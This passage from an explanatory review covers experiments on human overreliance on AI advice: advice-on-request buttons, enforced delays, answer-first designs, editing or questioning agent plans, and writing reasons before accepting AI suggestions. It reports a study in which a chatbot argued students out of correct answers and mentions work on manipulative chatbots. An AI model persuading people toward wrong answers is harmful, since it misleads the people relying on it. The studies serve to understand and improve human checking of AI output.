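"I don't know" answers almost vanished in both cases. Without payment, they fell from 32% of answers to 2% when people had to request the advice, and from 35% to 1% when it appeared automatically. People with the button were slightly more accurate, but the two groups were in separate experiments and were not randomly assigned between them, so the difference may come from the samples.

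The button made so little difference because people kept pressing it. Without payment, they asked for advice on an average of 5.27 of the six questions, which makes the on-demand design close to an automatic one with an extra click.

Payment changed this somewhat. Paid participants asked the AI on an average of 4.53 questions, said "I don't know" a little more often and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken payment's effect on how often people declined to answer, but it did not. Payment and AI seem to have acted separately. But payment closed only a small part of the gap between people with and without AI. If the table's figures are shares of all six questions, people without AI would have lost about 3 cents in total, and people with the button about 36 cents.

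With these payments, answering makes sense only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. In an earlier experiment in the series, when money was involved, people without AI rated their confidence at 38 out of 100 and people with AI rated theirs at 74. Someone who is 74% sure should answer, so the poor decision to answer came from wrongly believing that the AI's answer was probably right.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was bad. But participants had no way of knowing that, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments. Three stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. More worryingly, people with AI gave fewer correct answers in total than people without it. Some of them must have given up answers they knew, or could have worked out, and used the AI's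 instead.

These experiments compare AI with no AI, so they don't measure what a button adds over automatic display. Measuring that requires randomly assigning people to one or the other, with an AI that is sometimes wrong. The food experiment did this in 2021 and found no significant advantage for the button over the other designs, although the forcing designs as a group did better than automatic display.

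In a more recent study, *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), 66 people solved Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a grid to free a red one. In one version, players pressed a button for help. In the other, the AI took over after the player had been idle for a period the player had set beforehand. Each second cost 1 cent and each AI move 5 cents. Players did about equally well in both versions, but had a better opinion of the AI when it stepped in by itself, so users may prefer not having to ask for help. The AI always played the shortest solution, so players had no mistakes to catch.

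Writing tools that offer suggestions only on request avoid interrupting the writer, unlike the tool used for the opinion pieces described earlier, which showed a sentence whenever the writer paused. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) tested an editor that offered a single sentence in grey when the writer asked. Their 176 participants still felt less ownership of the text than of an email they wrote without AI, by 0.85 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. The comparison is imperfect because the texts written with AI were proposals and cover letters, and no group saw suggestions automatically.

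When Zhang and colleagues matched the suggestions to a sample of the writer's own style, writers felt more ownership of their text, by 0.43 points, but also took about five percentage points more of it from the AI. A writer's sense of ownership is therefore a poor guide to how much of the text came from the AI.

### Waiting before the suggestion, or after it

Users can't skip a delay, so it avoids the problem of people pressing the button every time. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form their own idea of the answer during the 30-second wait and then compare the AI's suggestion with it. But people can also spend the wait looking at their phones, because the delay doesn't require them to think about the task.

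It may matter whether the pause comes before or after the suggestion. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested each at a different level of users' trust in the AI. When trust was below 5 out of 10, the screen showed "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the recommendation. This did not noticeably improve reliance or accuracy. When trust was above 8, users saw the recommendation immediately but had to wait ten seconds before finalizing their decision. Here both reliance and accuracy improved.

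The pause after the recommendation gives people something to check while they wait, which might explain the result. The test is inconclusive, though, because the early pause was meant to stop distrustful users from rejecting good advice, while the late one was meant to stop trusting users from accepting bad advice. A fair comparison would test both pauses on the same users.

In Rastogi and colleagues' anchoring experiment, the extra time that helped people also came after the suggestion. But they had 25 seconds instead of 10, according to *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI self-diagnosis, and could use the time as they liked. An enforced wait may help much less if people were under no time pressure to begin with.

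Delaying suggestions also slows people down. If each suggestion took 30 seconds to appear, someone who handles 100 a day would spend 50 minutes waiting. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, 47.5 of those minutes would come before correct suggestions. This is why both *Adjust for Trust* and Buçinca and colleagues favour adaptive designs, which step in only when a mistake seems likely or the user seems too trusting. Those moments are hard to predict, partly because the system doesn't know exactly which of its suggestions are wrong.

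### Answering first

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's is the most demanding of the three designs, and has the clearest rationale. A person who has already reached an answer can compare it with the suggestion. If the two differ, at least one is wrong, and the person knows to check the case more closely.

The same commitment can make people stubborn. Having given an answer, they may defend it against a suggestion that is better. The two measures from the hotel-review study describe both sides of this. Let *q* be the share of first answers that are right, *h* the share of right first answers that people keep when the AI is wrong (relative self-reliance), and *w* the share of wrong first answers that people give up when the AI is right (relative AI reliance). Suppose the task has two options, people are equally likely to be right at first whether or not the AI is,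 and nobody abandons an answer that the AI agrees with. Then

adherence rate = *q* + (1 − *q*) · *w*

override rate = *q* · *h*

The override rate cannot exceed *q*. Answering first helps people catch the AI's errors only where they could have got the answer right by themselves. If they make the same mistake as the AI, they see agreement and have no reason to look again. Research reviewed in *What's the Difference?* suggests that agreement makes things worse by making people more certain of their first judgment.

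An AI might be right 75% of the time, and people working alone 60% of the time. Stubborn people who keep 95% of their right answers and give up 5% of their wrong ones would catch 57% of the AI's errors, but their final accuracy would be about 61%, hardly better than working alone. More open-minded people might keep 70% of their right answers and give up 70% of their wrong ones. Their accuracy would be 76.5%, even though they would catch only 42% of the AI's errors.

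Experts can be about as stubborn as the first group. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars. Each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's assessment and could revise it afterward.

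The eight who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 judgments, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. Their experience partly justifies revising so little, but the AI was more accurate (94% against their 90%), so on average they would have gained by following its suggestions more often.

The eleven radiologists who saw the AI's suggestions at once relied on them more. The AI put a red flag on any finding it rated at least 60% likely. These radiologists reported 48% of findings as present when the AI rated them 60 to 65% likely, but 20% when it rated them 55 to 59% likely. The AI's confidence was almost the same in both ranges, so most of the jump probably came from the flag. Among the radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's suggestions, the figures were 40% and 25%, a jump about half as large.

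Answering first therefore weakened anchoring, but it reduced the AI's influence when the AI was right as well as when it was wrong. On findings that experts usually agree about, radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they scored 94% against 96%. The AI was seldom wrong, so if it was as accurate on these findings as on the whole set, the two-point loss outweighs the four-point gain by almost eight to one. With 19 radiologists, all these differences are uncertain. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who answered first and 91% for the rest.

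Radiologists showed hardly any anchoring on findings that needed urgent care. Both groups reported about two-thirds of the urgent findings that the AI had flagged. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people may put more effort into the diagnoses that matter most. That would fit the effort account, and it implies that an answer-first step may help least with the high-stakes decisions designers especially want to improve.

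Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion took no extra time, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray. But radiologists who answered first found the AI useful for only 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, and were more likely to feel that it slowed them down. People who have just finished a diagnosis may see little point in reconsidering it. Asking for a first prediction did little for accuracy in earlier experiments with non-experts either. Fogliato and colleagues cite one that found marginal gains and another that found no difference.

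Students talking to a persuasive chatbot gave up their first answers much more readily than radiologists, whose expertise gives them a reason to hold on to theirs. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked psychology students 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and had them rate their confidence. The students then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and answered those again.

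In the third of the four experiments, with 420 students, each student's last discussion was about the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The assistant argued for the wrong answer, and 42% of students gave up their correct answer after the conversation. When the assistant only stated that the wrong answer was correct, without arguing for it, 17% did. So committing firmly to an answer first protected students fairly well against a bare suggestion, but much less well against a chatbot that could argue.

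The students did better when they learned the right answer after each discussion. Among those whose assistant had been wrong all four times before, 21% switched answers on the last question if they had received this feedback. Without it, 48% switched, even though they had seen the assistant contradict two of their most confident correct answers. Jones and colleagues had every student answer first, so they can't say how many more would have gone wrong without that step. Their results suggest that a first answer is much more useful if people later find out who was right, but they often don't in everyday work.

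The food experiment may show the same weakness. If people in its answer-first version initially found the right ingredient 49% of the time, as people working alone did, and ended near the 27% average for forcing designs, then almost half of those who were right must have switched to the AI's mistake. This is only an inference from averages, but it would mean that many people gave up a correct answer even though the ingredient was visible in a photograph.

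Checking an AI's answer can also make people's own answers worse, even when they answered before seeing it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 hard questions each, about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each of two answers was to be correct. They then saw an answer and argument from GPT-4, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and adjusted their estimate. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes and estimated again.

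This is far more checking than most people do, and participants earned $17.50 a question for it. Yet they became more confident in the AI's answer after the research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose more when the answer was right, so the research had some value. But their final accuracy was about 74%, no better than the AI's 75%. In a second wave, participants could also earn $15 for each correct answer, and they too became more confident in the AI's wrong answers.

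Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer from an AI usually contains many true statements. Someone who checks three statements and finds them correct may feel they have verified the answer, even though the error is in a fourth. Half the participants also received a list of research questions written by the AI to help them check its answer. The list did not improve their accuracy, and experts judged only about 40% of the questions likely to be helpful.

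Another possible explanation is that the web is also misleading on questions that mislead a language model, in which case even an unbiased researcher would drift towards the wrong answer. Comparing these participants with people who did the same research without seeing the AI's answer would help to separate the two explanations, but Recchia and colleagues had only ten such people. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. The two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who saw the AI's answer, and the two worst scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answer held anyone back.

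In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people make a first guess and then question a chatbot about similar topics. First guesses were right about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. People then moved strongly towards the chatbot's answer. Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers. They moved less than the other half and were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but they were not significantly more accurate overall.

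In both of these experiments the first answer was close to a guess, so committing to it gave people little to defend and little to compare the AI's answer with. They did the 20 minutes of research after seeing the AI's answer. An answer-first design could put that research before the AI's answer, so that people commit to an answer they have worked out. This would take no more time than the checking these participants already did.

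## Does having users edit or question the AI's instructions make them check the steps?

The previous section dealt with single answers, such as an ingredient or a diagnosis, but many AI systems now propose a series of steps. Before it books a trip or writes a report, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by operating other software) may show the user an execution plan, which is a list of proposed steps to review. Two experiments directly tested whether editing the plan or answering questions about it helps people notice its mistakes, as designers hope, and found little evidence that it does.

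### Why a list of steps is hard to check

A step that looks sensible on its own can be wrong because of the steps before it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, used puzzles in which a robot carries balls between rooms. An instruction to move from room 1 to room 2 is wrong if the robot is in room 3, and only a reader who has followed every earlier move will know that. A six-step plan has 15 pairs of steps that might conflict, and a twenty-step plan has 190.

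Longer plans are also more likely to contain a mistake. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, a six-step plan has no mistakes about 74% of the time and a twenty-step plan about 36% of the time. Most twenty-step plans would therefore contain a mistake, but someone reading one line by line would find nearly every step correct, and early success like that makes people stop reading.

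A missing step is harder to notice than a wrong one because no line on the screen contains the mistake. *How2Everything* (2026), a project that tests language models on everyday instructions, gives the example of house-training advice that leaves out praising the dog after it goes outside. To notice the gap, readers must already know the procedure or work it out from the goal, which is the effort they hoped the AI would save them. Even researchers can find it hard to say what a procedure must contain. The project lists a red lentil dhal recipe as a critical failure because it soaks the lentils for 30 minutes instead of 8 hours, though many cooks don't soak red lentils at all.

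Language models skip steps, some much more than others. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tested models on procedures of 5 and 95 steps. For the worst-affected model, the share of outputs with exactly the right number of steps was 57 percentage points lower on the long procedures, but it changed little for two others. Only 37% of the outputs with the right number of steps had every step correct, so a list of the expected length is weak evidence that the work is sound.

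People can also see a mistake happen and let it pass. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants reviewed the work of agents that had kept going after an initial error. They said they overlooked where the error began because they had expected the agent to correct itself later.

If the whole plan counts as one suggestion, the table of four outcomes also covers omissions. A plan that lacks a necessary step is then a wrong suggestion, and approving it is overreliance.

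### Letting people edit the plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people online used an assistant built on GPT-3.5, an older language model. The assistant handled six everyday requests in a simulated environment, with no real money or travel at stake.

About half of the participants could edit the assistant's plan before it started work. They had four controls:

- add a step
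- delete a step, along with any sub-steps under it
- rewrite the text of a step
- split one step into two

The researchers separately varied whether people controlled the execution. When people had step-by-step control, the assistant showed each action before taking it. They could approve the action, ask in words for a different one, or choose an action themselves and fill in the details. Of the four resulting groups, one had both kinds of involvement, two had only one kind, and one had neither.

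He and colleagues scored every plan from 1 to 5. Three of the original plans were perfect and three were flawed.

| Request | Original plan quality | Quality after editing | Right result: no involvement | Editing only | Step control only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
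| Book a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing slightly improved the worst plan, for exchanging currency, but made the TV repair plan and all three perfect plans worse. People with both editing and step control got the right result most often, but only 56% of the time, compared with 54% for the assistant alone. Neither editing nor step control had a significant overall effect on the results.

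Participants also judged whether they could trust each plan to produce a correct outcome. Those judgments were right 50 or 51% of the time in every group. The figures for each task show that people were trusting almost every plan rather than guessing. Those who couldn't edit trusted about 87% of the perfect plans and about the same share of the flawed ones. One participant who could edit admitted leaving most plans alone because "they looked fine".

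The trust score needs careful reading because He and colleagues count trust in a plan as correct only when the plan earned a 5. When the assistant worked alone, the flawed credit card plan still led to the right result 78% of the time. The perfect plan for Japan did so only 6% of the time, because the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Someone who trusted the first plan and doubted the second would have predicted the outcomes well but scored zero on both. Across the experiment, about a third of perfect plans ended in a wrong result, so checking the plan carefully can't replace checking how the assistant carries it out.

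The currency plan shows how hard it can be to predict an omission. The user had asked for two transactions, and the plan put both in one step. The assistant performed only one action per step, so it carried out one transaction and skipped the other. Comparing the plan with the request would not have exposed the problem, because the plan included both transactions. To prevent it, participants had to remember a rule from the tutorial about how the software processed plans, then split the step. Those who noticed the problem only during execution could not change the plan.

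Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one. They deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. To add a step, a person has to think of something that isn't on the screen, which deleting doesn't require. Deletions may also explain some of the damage, since sub-steps often held details the assistant needed, and some participants complained that the plans were too detailed.

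Editing made the work more mentally demanding, more rushed and more frustrating. It also made people less confident in the plans, without making them better at telling good plans from bad ones. The effort account described earlier offers a partial explanation. A high-quality plan earned a bonus of 5 pence, which equals about 22 seconds of work at the study's pay rate of £8.10 an hour.

Whether editing helps overall depends on how many plans are flawed. Among people without step control, editing raised the success rate by 10 points on the currency task, which had a flawed plan, and lowered it by 20 points on the alarm task, which had a perfect one. If those effects were typical, editing would help overall only when more than two-thirds of plans were flawed. With step control, the gain was 13 points and the loss was 7, so the threshold falls to about one-third. Two tasks are far too few for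 a reliable estimate, but as models improve, a growing share of plans will have no flaws for editing to fix.

Step control clearly helped on only one task, the trip to Japan, where it raised the success rate from about 5% to 23% because people could reject the unsuitable itinerary when the assistant proposed it. A specific itinerary is easier to compare with a request than an abstract step such as "select an itinerary". More than three-quarters of the people with this control still ended up with a wrong result.

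Sending a plan back to the AI for revision did no better in the robot study. Chen and colleagues had 30 people choose one of two lines from which the AI should rewrite its plan, then accept or reject the new version. They judged 1.38 out of 2 plans correctly on average, compared with 1.52 without a revision. Their trust in the planner was somewhat higher after a revision, at 4.45 on a seven-point scale against 3.85. Neither difference was significant, and two plans per person is a very short test. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may assume the revision fixed the plan's mistakes, although the same model wrote both versions.

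### Asking questions about the plan

Questions about a plan can direct people's attention to its steps without letting them damage it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks. GPT-4o had written a plan for each task and a draft based on that plan. The researchers deliberately put errors in three of the plans. The plan for analysing product reviews had a wrong step, the one for reorganising meeting minutes lacked a necessary step, and the one for summarising a news article had irrelevant steps. Each error carried over into the draft.

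Participants read the plan and draft and rated how ready they were for use. What happened next depended on their group:

- The assumptions prompt had people pick at least one step and identify what the AI had assumed when it chose that step. They could select a suggested answer or write their own.
- The what-if prompt had people pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed.
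- A third group answered both prompts, one after the other.
- The control group simply clicked "Proceed".

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback for the AI. The researchers counted an error as caught if participants identified it in their feedback. No one had to justify accepting the work. Requiring a justification is a separate design.

In the study, overreliance was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt, and the difference between those two groups was the only significant one. The effect size implies a gap of at most about 19 percentage points. The assumptions group did not differ significantly from the group with no prompt, so this comparison can't show that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing. These results are more modest than the claim in the paper's abstract that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance".

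Even the significant result is less certain than it looks, because the test treated each person's answers on the three flawed plans as independent. Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for repeated answers from the same person, differences between tasks and participants' characteristics. Its estimates appear to reverse the finding, with accuracy at 33% with the assumptions prompt, 42% with both prompts, 52% with neither and 58% with the what-if prompt.

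The most likely explanation is that errors were coded as successes in the statistical model. The model also shows higher accuracy on the flawed plans, whereas the raw results show lower accuracy there. The paper's appendix describes the low figure for the assumptions prompt as fewer mistakes, which makes sense only if 33% is an error rate. With that correction, the assumptions prompt would have the best accuracy, 67%, compared with 48% for no prompt.

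That would support the abstract, but the appendix gives two conflicting results for this comparison. One analysis shows a clear difference between the assumptions prompt and no prompt (*p* = 0.002), and the other does not (*p* = 0.33). Correcting for multiple comparisons would not normally explain such a large gap. Until someone reanalyses the data, the safest reading is that the assumptions prompt did better than the what-if prompt and may or may not have done better than no prompt.

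The abstract's claim that people found the what-if prompt more helpful is also poorly supported. Ratings of the two prompts did not differ significantly. People rated the two prompts together highest, but that combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. In separate interviews with 12 people who had tried each prompt and the version without one, six preferred the assumptions prompt and four preferred the what-if prompt.

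These interviews show how a prompt can lead people to check. Before any prompt appeared, five of the 12 participants had concentrated on the draft, and three had used the plan only for reference. Answering the questions made people look at steps they had skipped, and they often went back to the source material. One person had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start checking. When asked about assumptions, they returned to one step and saw that the AI had assumed access to information that wasn't in the source.

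The assumptions prompt may work better because it turns a vague step into a claim that people can test against the source. The what-if prompt asks what would happen if a step failed, which leads people to think about how important the step is rather than whether it is correct. This explanation is plausible, but the two kinds of thinking overlapped in participants' accounts. Several people used the what-if prompt to question whether the plan made sense at all.

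Both prompts are about steps that are in the plan, so neither points users to a missing step. It is unclear from the experiment how much this matters, because each type of error appeared in only one task and Ghosh and colleagues did not set out to compare the error types.

### Making a missing step visible

A diagram can make some omissions easier to see. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns the record of an agent's finished work into a graph, with boxes for the steps and arrows for the data that passes between them. Users can open a box to see that step's inputs and outputs, change its settings and rerun it.

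Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed finished tasks, sometimes with the graph and sometimes with only the chat, the prompt and the output. Each task contained an error that arose when an agent carried out prompts written by researchers. Participants knew what the task was supposed to achieve and judged whether the agent had succeeded. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph (65%) and in 7 of 23 without it (30%), a significant difference.

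| Error | Noticed without graph | Noticed with graph |
|---|---|---|
| Treated a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sent two groups of articles to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Never wrote the non-fiction books to a third sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Read the existing reviews but did not use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The graph helped most when its shape showed the mistake. One participant saw branches leading to the first and second sheets and concluded that "there should be a third branch". The duplicate reviews were harder to notice. The graph had a box for reading the old reviews, because the agent had performed that step, but most people with the graph overlooked the missing arrow from that box to the later step that needed the information. The fictional place was a factual mistake inside a step, and the graph's layout didn't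 show it.

All of these tasks had gone wrong, so a participant who distrusted everything would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore measured something like the override rate and can't show whether the graph also led people to reject good work. The participants' explanations suggest that many did find the errors. With five or six sessions per cell, the figures for individual tasks are rough.

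How people used the graph mattered more than whether they opened it. Wu and colleagues sorted the sessions by what participants did:

| What participants did | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| No visible check | 0 of 3 |
| Looked only at the output | 1 of 10 |
| Looked only at the graph | 0 of 2 |
| Looked at both, but did not compare them | 4 of 8 |
| Compared different sources, such as the request and the output | 17 of 23 |

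People who looked only at the output often checked whether something was there, not whether it was correct. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the final sheet, and assumed the screening had worked. Participants chose how to check, so the more careful ones may have both compared sources and noticed more for other reasons. Still, comparing sources was also associated with success among people without the graph, who were right in 6 of the 10 sessions in which they did so.

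### Instructions for physical tasks

Augmented reality software can display instructions over a person's view of the workspace during cooking, assembly and laboratory work, where steps also depend on one another. *From Following to Understanding* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that this guidance makes people faster and more accurate, but may also make them less able to notice earlier mistakes and too reliant on the system. It proposes asking people questions during the task to make them think about the purpose of each step, much like the prompts for written plans.

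Some of the newest systems instead address mistakes people make when the instructions are right. *RegulAR* (2026) uses a graph of how steps depend on one another to detect a user's error, estimate its effect on later steps and show how to recover. In a study with 12 people, participants felt they understood the structure of the task better with RegulAR than with a version that used only an AI model. Such a system could make a wrong instruction harder to resist, because it might treat a sensible departure from the instruction as an error.

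*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found that novices in the laboratory with access to language models had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 monitored steps than those with only the internet. But the models did not consistently raise the share who completed the whole task. These results are about progress, so we can't tell from them whether participants would have noticed a wrong instruction.

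In the flight-simulator and evacuation-robot experiments described earlier, many people followed wrong instructions, but neither experiment gave them a written procedure to review or edit. An experiment that put a wrong step into a recipe or assembly guide, or left a step out, could help fill this gap. Some errors might be easier to catch in physical work, since a part that doesn't fit is obvious, but others may appear only when it is too late to undo them.

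### When an edit involves a check

People can improve the wording of a text without checking what it does. In *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026), 360 people played an investor who decides to withdraw from a startup and asks an AI assistant for a cancellation letter. For 60 of them, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment. Participants could send the letter, hold it or request changes. Requests for a different tone or wording produced a tidier letter with the same mistake, and only requests that addressed the substance produced a real cancellation.

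Forty-five of the 60 (75%) sent the suspension letter. They were not necessarily all careless, because 34 of them said afterwards that they wanted a suspension. Some of the 34 may have changed their minds, since 43% of people whose assistant had written the correct letter also preferred suspension by the end. The other 11 still wanted to cancel but had sent the suspension letter. On average, people in this group felt no more questioned or pressured than people who had received the letter they asked for, so the assistant's manner gave them little reason to look closely.

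Yang's participants could have found the mistake by comparing the letter with their own decision. The same kind of comparison was associated with success in Wu and colleagues' study and in the interviews about assumptions. Editing is likely to involve a check when people compare a step with something outside the plan, such as the original request, a source document or the result of running the step. Otherwise, they can delete, reword and rearrange steps while judging only whether the plan looks reasonable.

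An interface can make this comparison easier or harder. In the plan-editing experiment by He and colleagues, people had to change steps before they could see what action each one would produce. The researchers suggest showing the predicted action beside each step, so that people can see what an edit does before they commit to it. One participant wanted to plan, test, observe the result and then return to the plan. Wu and colleagues' tool allows something similar by letting people rerun a single step, and six of their 20 participants valued this when adapting a workflow for a new task. But adapted workflows succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions, compared with 13 of 23 for new prompts, and the difference was not significant.

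People can see an action and still approve it without comparing it with their request, as the trip to Japan showed. Approval prompts in coding agents carry the same risk. A company also can't tell from the number of edits whether people are checking. In He and colleagues' experiment, most of the people who could edit plans did so, but their judgments of those plans were right only half the time.

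## Does asking for reasons, or leaving the answer incomplete, make people think?

Ghosh and colleagues did not ask their participants to justify accepting an AI's work, but some university teachers already require this of students. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) cites instructors in Australia whose students keep a "decision log", in which they justify accepting or rejecting each AI output in 50 to 75 words. Tao and colleagues tested a lighter version of this requirement in a data science course at a US university.

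### Writing a reason for each decision

Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using educational data to test their position in a debate about teaching. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving the draft. Four were sound, and the researchers had designed the other four to contain known flaws:

- a made-up or misapplied theory, with fictitious references
- an irrelevant source of data
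- an illogical interpretation of possible results
- a structure unsuited to a proposal, with the hypothesis placed after a long background section

One of the researchers checked 152 of the suggestions by hand and found that 147 were as intended. Students saw all eight suggestions at once, with a note that AI content can include mistakes, but the instructors did not otherwise tell them to be critical. One group of 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion. Another 64 also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

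| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound suggestions (adherence rate) | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Rejected flawed suggestions (override rate) | 35% | 59% |
| Correct decisions overall | 58% | 72.5% |

Half of the suggestions were sound, so the share of correct decisions is the average of the adherence and override rates. That share was 58% when students didn't have to give reasons, (81 + 35) / 2, and 72.5% when they did, (86 + 59) / 2. Students who had to give reasons rejected, on average, about one more of the four flawed suggestions. The small rise in acceptance of sound suggestions could be due to chance.

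This result is better than those of most designs described so far, because students caught more errors without rejecting more good advice. Under the team-accuracy formula, such a change improves decisions however good the AI is, but the improvement shrinks as errors become rarer. Raising the share of flawed suggestions caught by 24 percentage points adds 12 points to overall accuracy when half the suggestions are flawed, but only 1.2 points when one in twenty is. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that current models make far fewer mistakes than the suggestions in their study contained.

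Writing reasons also takes time. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 seconds without, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion. If half the suggestions are flawed, students catch one more flaw for every three minutes of extra work. If one in twenty is flawed, and students are just as alert, catching one more takes about half an hour. The Australian logs require much more writing. Eight justifications of 50 to 75 words total 400 to 600 words, whereas the average draft in this experiment was 359 words.

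It isn't clear why the requirement worked. Writing a reason slows people down, and being asked for one may hint that some suggestions are doubtful. Tao and colleagues argue that suspicion alone can't explain the result, because students did not reject more of the sound suggestions. That rules out blanket suspicion, but the hint could still have made students look harder and find real flaws. The researchers propose adding a group that writes something equally demanding without evaluating the suggestions, to separate the effect of giving reasons from that of spending time.

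### Right decisions for the wrong reasons

Tao and colleagues read the 256 reasons students gave for their decisions about flawed suggestions, and many were shallow. Students who accepted a flawed suggestion most often wrote something vague, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others applied a general rule without considering the specific case. One student accepted the fabricated theory because "extra evidence always nice". Several justified accepting the unsuitable structure by repeating the AI's claim that it would improve the flow.

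Students failed to recognise fabrication more often than any other flaw, even when they rejected the suggestion. Only 14 of the 64 mentioned that the theory or its references were wrong. Another 18 rejected the suggestion only because it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. Those 18 count as having caught the error, but they might well have accepted a made-up theory that supported their side.

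Students did better with the illogical interpretation, where 22 identified the flaw in the reasoning. A careful reader can find such a flaw in the text, whereas checking a reference takes a search or knowledge of the field. For the irrelevant data, 20 students said that the source fell outside the topic or scope of their proposal. Students who rejected the unsuitable structure most often said the change was unnecessary, which may or may not reflect a considered judgment. Some students wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion, so they had a perfect override rate without identifying any flaws.

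The students who recognised the fabrication looked up the source, knew enough about learning theory to find the claim odd, or held back because they weren't sure it was true. Because asking for reasons can prompt people to use knowledge they already have but can't give them more, Tao and colleagues warn that it may mostly help students who are already well prepared. They could not test this because the exercise was anonymous and they had no measure of what each student knew beforehand.

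Forcing designs have failed in at least one specialised task, predicting violence by psychiatric patients. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defending people against manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

More specific questions might produce better reasons. Tao and colleagues suggest telling students which aspects of a suggestion to evaluate and what evidence to look for before accepting it. If the AI suggests a reference, the form could ask whether the student has found the article. This is similar to Ghosh and colleagues' prompt about assumptions.

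The exercise was also ungraded, so students had little to gain from giving careful reasons. Grading the reasons might lead students to put in more effort, or just to write more. The researchers did not assess whether the revised proposals were better, which is what a teacher would most want to know.

### One button or eight decisions

AI writing assistants often return a long list of changes and ask whether to apply them all. Accepting everything takes one click, while accepting only some changes means judging and selecting them one by one. Tao and colleagues expected students to accept everything less often if they had to decide on each suggestion separately.

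To test this, they gave a further 62 students a choice between accepting all the suggestions, rejecting all of them and accepting some. Twenty students (32%) accepted all. In the group that had to make eight separate decisions without giving reasons, 20 of 65 (31%) accepted all. Removing the option to accept everything at once seems to have made almost no difference to how many students did so.

A configuration error prevented students who chose to accept some suggestions from selecting more than one, so the researchers had to discard those selections. The experiment therefore can't show whether an accept-all button leads people to accept more flawed suggestions overall. About as many students accepted everything with the button as without it, but the groups were so small that a true difference of 15 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The three-way choice also presented selecting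 as an easy option, whereas a chatbot that asks only whether to apply everything leaves users to think of selecting suggestions themselves and type out their selection.

Extra clicks probably did so little because students who accepted everything saved time mostly by not reading closely. In the group without reasons, these students took a median of 53 seconds, or less than seven seconds per suggestion, while the others took about 15 seconds per suggestion. A click takes perhaps a second, so separate buttons barely reduce the time saved by accepting everything.

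When students had to give reasons, the share who accepted everything fell to 16% (10 of 64). The evidence for this drop is borderline (*p* = 0.068 against the group that made separate decisions without reasons, and *p* = 0.050 against the group with the accept-all option). Accepting everything saved more time in this group than in the other two. Students who did it took 123 seconds, compared with 297 for the rest of the group. If students had only wanted to finish quickly, the requirement to give reasons should have made accepting everything more tempting.

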